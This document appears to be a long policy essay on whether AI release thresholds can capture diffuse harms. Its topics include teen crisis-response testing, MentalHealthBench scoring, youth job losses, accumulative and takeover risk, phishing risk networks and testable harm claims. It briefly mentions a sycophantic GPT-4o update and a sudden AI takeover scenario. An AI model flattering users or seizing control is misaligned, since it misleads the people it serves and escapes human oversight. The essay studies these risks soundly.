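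In its wider testing, the group received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, and inferred that alerts depend on a long history of such conversations. But those accounts had probably also been linked for much longer than three hours, so the delay could explain some of the difference. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a day, and then disclosing a crisis.

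OpenAI's objection doesn't explain the missed referrals. Teenagers whose parents have not linked an account still get ChatGPT for Teens, but without the alerts, so linking an account should not affect the quality of the replies. Common Sense Media also ran its main set of crisis prompts over several weeks.

Common Sense Media acknowledges weaknesses in its assessment. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new settings may not have caused the decline. The group also didn't calculate how closely its scorers agreed. Not knowing the cause matters less when judging whether the product meets a pass mark than when comparing results before and after a change, because a pass mark applies to the product teenagers are using now.

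Funding could be another concern, because the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. This is less of a worry because the institute didn't give ChatGPT a good rating.

Common Sense Media asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe, but couldn't make the company do either. Its report came out seven weeks after the launch. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) quoted the institute's director, who thought OpenAI had rushed the product to market. The 95% bar has a measure and a cut-off, but it can't work as a release threshold unless OpenAI or a regulator agrees to act on it.

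### MentalHealthBench

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a test that it could run before a launch. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented the test as a way to look beyond emergencies, the focus of most earlier evaluations. Anyone can use it, so outsiders can compare models from different companies.

According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, the test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations. OpenAI generated them to resemble the ways people use chatbots, without exposing anyone's private messages. The invented users include adults, teenagers, carers and clinicians. About 650 of the conversations are not acute, 221 are highly serious, and 344 are emergencies.

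More than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries helped write the marking scheme. For each conversation, two experts independently listed what a good or bad reply would contain, and a third reviewed their lists. Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. A model answers each conversation four times, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, marks the answers.

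OpenAI reported that models had improved but still had trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation was. Common Sense Media found similar faults in ChatGPT for Teens. Before the launch, almost every reply to a prompt that warranted a crisis resource contained a question, often one checking whether the teenager was safe, but only 13% did after the launch.

A good score on MentalHealthBench would not show that a model is safe to release. OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the results, so the scores still need an independent check. The grader might miss some of the same problems as the models it grades. The test grades what the model writes in synthetic conversations, so it can't measure whether a person felt better, called a friend or came to depend on ChatGPT.

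An average can also hide a dangerous reply. If points are added up, a reply that earns 5 points on each of nine items but loses 10 for encouraging self-harm would still score 35 out of 45, or 78%. A developer that wanted to use the test as a threshold would need a separate limit on the most harmful replies that applied whatever the average.

A model's average score on *HealthBench*, an earlier test of 5,000 health conversations, depends on the mix of topics. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in it. About 89 of them concerned postpartum depression, 15 a suicidal crisis, 5 eating disorders and only 3 psychosis. A model could fail all three conversations about psychosis and its overall score would barely change. The paper recommends reporting results for each topic and comparing them with human experts' performance.

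The mix of topics in MentalHealthBench doesn't match how often they come up in ChatGPT. Emergencies make up 28% of the test but a far smaller share of real use, so a developer can't estimate how many ChatGPT users receive bad replies by multiplying the overall score by the number of users.

### From a score to a number of people

A developer can make a rough conversion if it has a failure rate for one kind of crisis and an estimate of how many users are in that crisis. For people at risk of suicide, the calculation might be:

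1.2 billion weekly users × 0.15% at risk × 1% who get a bad reply = 18,000 people a week

Each part of the calculation is an assumption:

- ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's September announcement gave the figure as more than one billion, and Digital Trends reported more than 900 million. With 900 million users, the result would be 13,500.
- The share at risk is still 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 for signs of suicidal planning.
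- Each person at risk receives one reply that matters, and 1% of those replies are bad. The 1% is close to the failure rate that OpenAI reported for its newer models in simulated conversations about self-harm.
- Real people in crisis write like the simulated ones, and ChatGPT treats them the same way.

Assuming one reply per person makes the largest difference, because someone in distress may exchange dozens of messages with ChatGPT. The table compares that assumption with 20 replies per person, each with the same independent chance of being bad.

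| Share of replies that are acceptable | People with a bad reply, if each gets one reply | People with at least one bad reply, if each gets 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 252,000 | 1.7 million |
| 95% | 90,000 | 1.2 million |
| 99% | 18,000 | 328,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,800 | 36,000 |

The figures for 20 replies are probably too high, because bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations and so reach fewer people than they would if the failures were independent. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would also overstate the yearly total, because it would count many people more than once.

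These are also counts of bad replies, not injuries. A reply that leaves out a hotline number may do no harm to someone who already has a therapist, while a reply that helps a person plan a suicide could be fatal. To estimate deaths or injuries among the 18,000 people, researchers would need to know how much a bad reply changes what people go on to do. Converting percentages into numbers of people is still useful, because a score of 99% can sound reassuring even when the other 1% is a large number of people.

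A developer would still have to choose whether to set the cut-off as a percentage or as a number of people. With a score of 99%, a chatbot with 12 million users would give bad replies to 180 people a week on the same assumptions. ChatGPT would need a score of 99.99% to match that number. A company with a billion users can prevent far more harm with a single fix and can afford more testing. That is a reason to require the higher score, even though it seems unfair to the company, since each ChatGPT user would then be much safer than each user of the smaller chatbot.

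Testing for such a low failure rate is feasible with simulated users. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 independent replies without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. Transluce has already simulated more conversations than that. Marking the replies is harder, because an automated marker that wrongly passed even a few bad ones could make an unsafe model appear to meet the standard.

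## Can effects on society be tied to one model's release?

A drop in graduate hiring is much harder to trace to one model than a failed security test is, because employers use many AI models and also respond to interest rates, remote work and the state of the economy. A developer that wanted to hold back a model to protect jobs would need to know how many jobs that one release would eliminate.

### Why one release is hard to isolate

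Effects on society are hard to tie to one model because people use many models at once. An accounting firm may use ChatGPT, Claude and bookkeeping software built on a third company's model. If it hires two fewer graduates, even its managers may not know which product led to the change. Attribution was easier when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, because it had few rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online labour platform, where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after the launch. A new model now joins dozens of others, so comparing conditions before and after its release reveals much less.

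Effects also arrive late. A company may take a year to test a model, reorganise a department and hire fewer graduates. The median lead at the top of Epoch AI's capability index lasts only about seven weeks, so several better models will probably have appeared by then. A regulator who traced the drop in hiring to the original model might find that its developer had already retired it.

Competing models reduce the marginal effect further. Suppose a developer expects its new model to lead firms to cut 10,000 junior jobs, but 80% of those cuts would happen without it because firms would buy an equally good model from a competitor. Withholding the model would then save 2,000 jobs. If a similar model reached the remaining firms two months later, those jobs would last only two months longer.

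Every developer can use this reasoning to excuse its own release. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and any one of the models is enough to cause all 10,000 job cuts. Each developer can truthfully claim that its own release makes no difference, yet the jobs would survive if all five held back. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise company safety frameworks on similar grounds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the frameworks compare a new model with AI that is already available, rather than with what people could do without AI. They warn that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks.

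OpenAI's fixed baseline of about 2021 avoids that drift. It suits a government deciding whether to regulate the industry, because the government needs to know how much harm AI has added in total. But a developer deciding whether to hold back a model needs to know how much of that harm it could prevent.

### A 19% gap in young people's jobs

Employment is a good test of whether anyone can solve this problem, because economists have unusually detailed data on it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups according to how many of their tasks a language model could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.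 The economists then compared young people's employment in exposed jobs with the level it would have reached if it had kept pace:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% lower

The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025, so it had widened within a year. Older workers had no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses. Firms had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker, and employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers.

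Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive, not causal. The main rival explanation is remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires when they estimated the effects separately. When they estimated them together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Their data covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.

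The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, according to the Harvard economist David Deming's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. When ChatGPT was released, the junior share of new hires was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level. Deming suggests that junior employees are worth less to a firm when they work from home, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also pointed to remote work and found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates, as OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reported.

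Brynjolfsson's team tested this explanation on the payroll data. Before any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed group had fallen by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for remote work reduced the estimate only to 15 points. Among jobs that people can't do from home, more exposed occupations also did worse. The team accepts that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the others by mid-2020. But those occupations have since lost about 30 points, so the end of the boom can account for less than half of the fall.

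Adjusting for education changes the estimate more, cutting it from 18 points to 9, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. The pandemic may have left new graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge universities teach. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect the economists want to measure.

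The evidence makes it plausible that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but it doesn't establish by how much. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank concluded that rising youth unemployment in the euro area could not yet be attributed specifically to AI or remote work on the existing evidence.

### No spike in graduate unemployment

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect on jobs in a monthly US government survey. They chose the summer of 2026 because they thought it might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to appear. Infobae reported that unemployment that summer was 7.3% among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study. The summer rate had been as low as 6.3% in 2022 and as high as 7.8% in 2024, so 7.3% was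 not unusual.

Fairlie and Wu also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence of a link between unemployment and the availability of remote work.

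This result doesn't refute the payroll study, because the two measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales manager is missing from the count of young programmers, but is not unemployed. That person may still have lost something, such as higher pay later or the career they trained for, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure. The survey also covers far fewer young workers than the payroll records, so a modest change could fail to show up in it.

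Fairlie and Wu warn that people graduating in 2027 and later could be harder hit if firms use AI more intensively. They think finding out will take several more years of data. A developer would release many models in that time.

### Which release would a cut-off stop?

Suppose the leading developers had agreed to stop releasing models once young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs fell 10% in relative terms. The table applies that cut-off to several estimates from Brynjolfsson's paper, all for workers aged 22 to 25.

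| Measure | Result | Past 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records, two most exposed groups against the other three | 19% lower | Yes |
| Payroll records, most exposed group against the least exposed | 18 points lower | Yes |
| Same comparison, allowing for education | 9 points lower | No |
| Same comparison, allowing for education, interest rates and remote work | 8 points lower, could be zero | No |
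| Census Bureau survey, most exposed against least exposed, 2022 to 2024 | 2 points lower, could be zero | No |

The Census Bureau survey covers a shorter period, but the payroll records show a gap of 13 points over roughly the same years. The figures from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. A developer that wanted to keep releasing models could defend using any of the last three rows, and a campaigner could defend using either of the first two.

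Fixing the measure in advance would prevent developers from choosing the most convenient estimate. However, the economists changed their main measure as they learned more. In earlier versions of the paper, they emphasised an estimate that adjusted for events at individual firms, which was 13% in the data to July 2025. They now prefer the simpler comparison because it requires fewer modelling choices. A threshold based on the earlier estimate would have tied developers to a number that the economists no longer emphasise.

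Even with an agreed measure, a release rule would stop the wrong model. Suppose OpenAI had promised in 2025 to hold back its next flagship model if the gap reached 18%. The economists reported the 19% gap in August 2026, days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The rule would have stopped Astra, which no employer had used in the period the data cover, while the models employers had been using stayed on sale.

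Economists also could not calculate one model's share of the gap, which widened by four percentage points between July 2025 and June 2026. If AI caused all of that widening, and a new model took the lead every seven weeks, about seven models would each account for roughly 0.6 points. The estimate of 18 points has a margin of error of about 7 points in either direction, so an effect of 0.6 points would be too small to detect, even if everyone agreed that AI was the cause.

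A developer might do better to set a limit on how customers use its own model. Brynjolfsson's team used Anthropic data on whether Claude users hand over a task (automation) or work through it with the model's help. Across occupations, each standard deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25. A developer could give a new model to a few hundred firms and record how often they hand it entire tasks that junior staff used to do.

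This would be evidence about one model, and it would be available before a full launch. But the link between automation and employment is a correlation across occupations, and a model that automates more might also help firms grow and hire. The economist Anders Humlum has observed that the firms spending the most on AI subscriptions are also hiring the most, Infobae reported, though that may only mean that successful firms can afford both. A high rate of automation would justify examining a model more closely, but it is too uncertain a proxy to justify stopping a release.

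### Harms that build up

The total harm from AI can be large even when it is hard to blame on one release. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that a catastrophe could result from many lesser harms. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

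The harms have to interact for this to happen. For example, AI-generated falsehoods may reduce trust in the news, job losses may make people angrier at their government, and cyberattacks may disrupt services people depend on. A government that people no longer trust would find it harder to respond to any of these. A financial crisis could then do far more damage than it would in a healthier society. A reviewer who examined each cause alone would conclude that its damage was limited and reparable.

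*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen without anyone intending it, because each decision to replace a worker might make sense for the employer.

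These arguments are a serious objection to OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, which excludes slow harms that look reparable one at a time. But they are a poor basis for a limit on each release. Suppose society could tolerate 10 units of damage, and each release adds one. A limit of two units per release would never block a model, so the total would pass 10 at the eleventh release. A limit of half a unit would block them all, including the first ten, which society could have tolerated.

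The better response to accumulating harm is to control the total. For air pollution, governments have capped the emissions of a whole industry and divided the allowance among its factories. For AI, they could tax automation, pay for retraining or slow the pace of releases across the industry. A collective rule also removes the excuse that a rival would have released a similar model anyway. Dividing an allowance among AI developers would be harder, though, because each developer's share of the harm is harder to measure than a factory's emissions.

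In Kasirzadeh's theory, one release could matter a great deal if society were already close to collapse, because a modest additional disruption could then trigger it. But nobody knows how close society is. Kasirzadeh suggests using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring to set critical thresholds, but she leaves their values outside the scope of her paper. Without those values, a developer can't tell whether its release would be harmless or would trigger a collapse.

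### Estimating risk from mixed evidence

Some researchers have tried to make thresholds for effects on society measurable. In its 2025 recommendations on intolerable AI risks, the Berkeley group argued that a verifiable threshold must account for a range of threats and their possible impacts, as well as a model's capabilities. Its 2026 paper on cyber threats adapts one of those recommendations into a sample threshold. A model crosses it if the model changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if it causes a rapid or dramatic change in the threats they face. This threshold depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, so testing the model alone could not show whether a model has crossed it.

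Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to estimate whether a model has crossed such a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written emails, and each arrow points from one variable to another that it influences. Researchers estimate how likely each starting condition is and how likely each effect is under every combination of its causes. A computer uses these estimates to calculate the probability of the final outcome, and recalculates it when new evidence arrives.

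The group's worked example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to obtain a password or other information. Its diagram links variables such as the language skill of AI models and the strength of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. In one experiment the group cites, 54% of people clicked on a link in emails that AI had researched and written for them, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Emails written by human experts drew clicks at about the same rate as the AI's.

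The paper doesn't carry the calculation through to a numerical result, but a small version with partly invented figures shows how it works. Suppose 30% of phishing emails are as good as the AI-written ones in that experiment, and that filters stop 80% of these and 90% of ordinary ones. The chance that a phishing email leads to a click is:

(0.3 × 0.2 × 0.54) + (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.12) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1%

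The next table shows how the results change if a new model doubles the share of high-quality emails, and then if companies respond by improving their filters.

| Situation | Share of high-quality emails | High-quality emails stopped | Ordinary emails stopped | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 30% | 80% | 90% | 4.1% |
| After the new model | 60% | 80% | 90% | 7.0% |
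| After the new model, with better filters | 60% | 95% | 95% | 1.9% |

If the threshold were 5%, the new model would cross it only if companies kept their old filters. A capability test would give the model the same score whichever filters companies used. The developer could delay the release until better filters were in place, instead of treating the model's writing skill as a permanent reason to withhold it.

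A network can also be used to infer the likely cause of an effect. In the first situation, high-quality emails account for 0.0324 of the total probability of 0.0408, so if an employee clicks on a phishing email, there is about a 79% chance that it was a high-quality one. This is a form of attribution that doesn't require identifying who wrote a particular email.

Expert opinion can fill gaps in the data. Researchers treat each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, so it matters less as real evidence accumulates. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of attacks succeed, and the researchers count this estimate as 20 cases. If they then observe 80 real attacks, of which 40 succeed, the combined estimate is 46 successes out of 100.

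A network for employment could include AI exposure, remote work, interest rates and education, but somebody would have to estimate how strongly each one affects hiring, and the economists disagree about that. With Lambert and Schindler's estimates, the network would attribute much less of the decline to AI than with those of Brynjolfsson's team. The calculation would help by making the disagreement easier to see, but it would not resolve it.

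The Berkeley group chose cyber threats partly because companies and governments already collect a lot of data on them, but it still found little information about incidents involving AI. It also acknowledges that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products, that experts disagree, that networks go out of date unless someone maintains them, and that no standard method exists for turning a model's test results into probabilities.

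Bayesian networks are therefore more useful for comparing options than for producing a single number that decides a release. If the estimated risk stays below the threshold under every plausible set of assumptions, the developer has a good argument for releasing the model. If it crosses the threshold under only some of them, the developer at least knows which assumptions to investigate first.

### Stopping a launch that nobody assessed

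A regulator can avoid most of these problems by asking whether the company assessed the risk before launch, instead of how much harm the product will do. This procedural threshold stops a launch when the assessment is missing, even if the product might turn out to be safe.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on certain risks to users and society. The European Commission acted on this rule in 2024 because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed a rewards scheme before launching it in France and Spain. The scheme, part of an app called TikTok Lite, gave people points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission was particularly worried that it would be addictive for children.

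On 22 April 2024, the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later. In August, TikTok made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to introduce another that would get around the commitment.

The Commission did not have to show that any child had become addicted, or separate TikTok Lite's effect from the effects of every other app on a child's phone. Collecting evidence of either would have taken years. The procedural rule also had all the parts of a release threshold. The measure was whether TikTok had completed an assessment, the cut-off was yes or no, the action was suspension, and the Commission had the power to decide.

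A similar rule could have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025. If it had required an assessment of effects on users, the lack of a sycophancy test would have been a reason to wait, and OpenAI would not have had to weigh the testers' doubts against the A/B results.

For employment, the rule could require a developer to name the occupations its model is most likely to affect, estimate how far customers will use the model to replace junior staff, and list the data the developer will monitor after launch. A developer could do this within weeks. The rule would make the developer, which knows most about the product, investigate the risk. It would also give labour ministries a forecast to check against later hiring figures, although they would still struggle to separate one model's effect from everything else that affects hiring.

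A company could satisfy the rule with a poor assessment, such as a 50-page document that lists every risk without measuring any. A regulator would therefore need minimum standards, such as a stated baseline, a test with real users where feasible, and a condition under which the company would reverse the launch. It would also have to decide which releases need an assessment, because AI developers update their products constantly and few updates have a critical impact. The April 2025 update might have escaped the rule because it revised a model already in use.

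A procedural threshold also can't stop a developer that completes a thorough assessment, predicts serious harm and launches anyway. To prevent that, the regulator would need the power to overrule the developer's decision to launch. It would then have to judge how much harm is too much, using the same uncertain evidence about jobs, trust and dependence that the procedural rule let it avoid.

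## Are claims of diffuse harm too broad or too hard to test?

A regulator that could block a launch would need a limited number of claims about harm and some way to test them. But some critics argue that the list of possible safety problems has no end once it includes effects on society. Others argue that people who predict such harm can explain away any study that fails to find it.

### The objection that the list has no end

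Albergotti (2024), a technology journalist, argued in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that no agency or profession can deal with every possible effect of AI. He compared AI safety to the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions.

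Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that extinction and unfair bank loans are different risks and need different names. John Tasioulas, director of an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that the 2023 AI summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", as Fearnley and Habli (2025) report in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*.

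These critics were arguing about the meaning of a term. Applied to a release decision, their complaint becomes an argument with three premises:

- Safety means preventing any harm that AI causes.
- Any model that millions of people use will harm some of them in some way.
- A developer should not release an unsafe model.

If all three are true, no developer should ever release a popular model. Companies will keep releasing models anyway, so somebody has to choose which harms count, and that person in effect decides which models the public gets. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, made a similar accusation when he told Albergotti that the confusion of terms benefits people who are "obsessed with the DEI stuff" and good at navigating bureaucracies.

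Some philosophers define AI safety as broadly as the argument requires. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. But this defines a field of research, not a condition for release. Medical researchers study every kind of illness, and regulators still approve drugs with side effects. Fearnley and Habli explain that safety engineers usually define a safe system as one without *unacceptable* risk of harm. Under that definition, the argument fails because a model can harm some people and still be safe enough to release.

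A long list of harms still causes a statistical problem. If a developer tests a harmless model for 20 unrelated harms, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 tests it is over 99%. The developer could lower the false-alarm rate of each of the 20 tests to 0.25%, but each test would then need nearly twice as many users, so every harm added to the list makes the others harder to detect. The study of suicidal planning that needed 287,000 users per group would need about 546,000.

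### Wider meanings of harm

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. A concept creeps vertically when people apply it to milder cases, and horizontally when they apply it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. It crept vertically to include single or unintentional acts, and horizontally to include shunning, online abuse and aggression between adults at work.

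Fearnley and Habli find both kinds of creep in AI safety. Safety engineers traditionally concentrated on damage to health, property and the environment, where damage to health meant physical injury or severe psychological harm. AI safety has crept vertically to include effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, and horizontally to include injustice, damage to democracy and human extinction.

This history doesn't prove that people exaggerate the newer harms. Haslam (2020) notes that he meant the term to describe a change, not to condemn it, and Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the widening of AI safety is progress. Yudkowsky in particular has reason not to rely on the history, because Fearnley and Habli count extinction risk among the additions. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes the history itself. She told Albergotti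 that AI safety had always been broad and that the British government was trying to narrow it.

Concept creep does create a practical risk for release decisions. If "harm" covers everything from a passing low mood to suicide, a developer could block a model because users felt sad when a conversation ended, or dismiss a serious warning by pointing out that most reported harms are mild. Both mistakes are harder to make when the release rule specifies how severe an effect must be to count.

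### Why precaution can forbid every option

One response to an open-ended list of possible harms is the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a threat before anyone has proved it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) criticises the strong version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He argues that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so this version forbids them all.

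For example, OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 greatly reduced poor responses to people in distress. Under the strong principle, OpenAI could not have released the update without proving that it was harmless. But keeping the older model running also put people at risk, and OpenAI could not have proved that model harmless either. Switching ChatGPT off would have taken it away from people who relied on it for support.

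This criticism applies less to the weak version of the precautionary principle. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, explains that this version covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and does not reverse the burden of proof. A developer could follow it without paralysis, but it would give little guidance on moderate, slow harms. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein argues for balancing costs against benefits instead.

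### Closing the list

A developer or regulator can answer the objection about scope by fixing the list of harms in advance, with rules for adding to it. OpenAI's five criteria are one such set of rules, although they exclude most effects on users and society. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set their scope differently in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres, but said those subjects deserved separate work. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommend that policymakers be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its cut-off.

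A list can also include worries that aren't reasons to block a release. *Bad If True*, from the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, supports a public register of digital harms that would be serious if they turned out to be real. Listing a harm would not confirm it. Researchers would use the register to decide what to study first, and harms would move up, down or off it as evidence arrived.

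A regulator could keep a long register of this kind and a much shorter list of harms that can stop a launch. Anyone proposing to move a harm to the short list might have to state how severe it is, provide a test that a developer can finish in a reasonable time, and name a result that would clear a model. Each entry could expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it. Different bodies could handle different entries, just as a new building may need separate approvals for its structure and its fire exits. This would partly address Albergotti's worry about overloaded agencies.

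Solana's suspicion still applies to whoever writes the short list, because they have a lot of power. But they would have to use it in public, before knowing which model would fail. Keeping the list narrow does not remove this power either. OpenAI chose its own criteria and used them to drop persuasion.

### The objection that no result counts against the claim

Even a short list of harms would be useless if nobody could ever show that a harm on it was absent. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how this happens. In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared many of the children's habits to an alcoholic's drinking. Researchers later asked almost the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media.

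Orben divides the cycle into four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians pass the problem to scientists. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start over. Before they can offer useful advice, another technology arrives and the public worries about that instead.

Orben writes that claims of harm are hard to refute during such a panic because critics are routinely told that the real effects will become clear only after more time has passed. A 1989 editorial in *Pediatrics* warned professionals not to play down the effects of television just because the research lacked straightforward statistical support.

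The objection to using such claims in a release decision is that no study could refute them. Suppose someone predicts that a chatbot will harm its users, and a study finds no harm. That person can reply that the harm is in a group the study missed or has yet to appear. Since this reply would fit any result, a developer that took the prediction seriously could never release the chatbot.

Treating the reply as an excuse is the weak step, because the reply is sometimes correct. The chatbot trials published so far were too small and too short to rule out an illness that is rare or slow to develop. The reply becomes an excuse only if the person making it won't say which group is at risk or how long the harm will take to appear.

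The history of panics is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to Orben, research did not resolve the earlier fears, and society moved on. Parents no longer worry about radio, but that doesn't prove radio was harmless to every child in 1941.

Claims about dangerous capabilities can be just as hard to refute as claims of diffuse harm, because a more skilful attacker might succeed where the testers failed. Developers deal with this by choosing the tests in advance and accepting that passing them does not prove the capability is absent. They could treat claims about effects on users the same way.

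### Turning a worry into a testable claim

A claim of harm becomes testable once it names a population, an outcome, a comparison, an effect size and a deadline. "AI companions are making young people dependent" has none of these except a vague population. A testable version, with invented figures, might be:

*Among people aged 18 to 24 who use a companion chatbot for at least 30 minutes a day, the new model will raise the share who score above an agreed cut-off for dependence from 10% to at least 13% after six months, compared with similar people randomly assigned to the old model. Researchers will publish the result by 31 December 2027.*

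The table shows how each part prevents a particular way of avoiding the result.

| Part | In the testable claim | What nobody can say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Heavy users aged 18 to 24 | "The harm was in a different group" |
| Outcome | A score above the agreed cut-off | "It harmed them in some way you didn't measure" |
| Comparison | Similar people using the old model | "They would have been better off with no chatbot" |
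| Effect size | A rise of at least 3 percentage points | "Any difference at all proves the point" |
| Deadline | Six months of use, with a publication date | "It is too early to tell" |

The study would need about 1,775 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point rise. If both groups ended at 10%, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −2 to +2 points, which would rule out the claimed 3-point rise. If the new model came out 1.5 points worse, the interval would be about −0.5 to +3.5 points, and the result would be inconclusive. The developer should decide in advance what to do about an inconclusive result, because studies of diffuse harm will often produce one.

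People who still believed in the harm could propose a new claim with a two-year deadline. But they would have to admit that the six-month claim had failed, and each further failure would make their next prediction less credible.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that published trials usually ask one person to quit social media while that person's friends keep using it. Critics of social media mostly care about what would happen if everyone used it less, and a trial in which one person quits can't refute a claim about that. For example, a teenager who quits alone may feel left out, but if a whole class quits together, the students may start meeting in the park.

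Chatbot trials have the same limitation. When Zhao's team paid people to give up AI assistants, everyone around them could still use the assistants. To test whether chatbots weaken friendships throughout a school, researchers would have to assign whole schools to different conditions, which is slower and more expensive. A developer deciding whether to release one new model can usually ask the narrower question, but it shouldn't present the answer as a verdict on chatbots in general.

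### "No evidence of harm"

A developer's claim that there is no evidence its model harms anyone means very little if nobody has looked for harm. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being harmful before any study, and a study then finds no harm. The table shows how much that result should reassure the developer, assuming that a study of a harmless model has a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm.

| Research so far | Chance the model is harmful after no harm is found |
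|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A study with a 10% chance of detecting real harm | 19% |
| A study with an 80% chance of detecting real harm | 5% |

The last figure comes from Bayes' rule. Of every 100 such models, 20 are harmful, and the study misses 4 of them. It also clears 76 of the 80 harmless ones. In total, 80 models pass, and 4 of those, or 5%, are harmful. The weak study clears 18 of the 20 harmful models, so the developer learns almost nothing when a model passes it.

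Sometimes nobody has looked for evidence of harm because the company holds the data. Orben and Matias (2025) open *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* with the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London inquest found that online content had contributed to her death. Consumer Reports describes how technology companies took years to give the coroner data about her final months.

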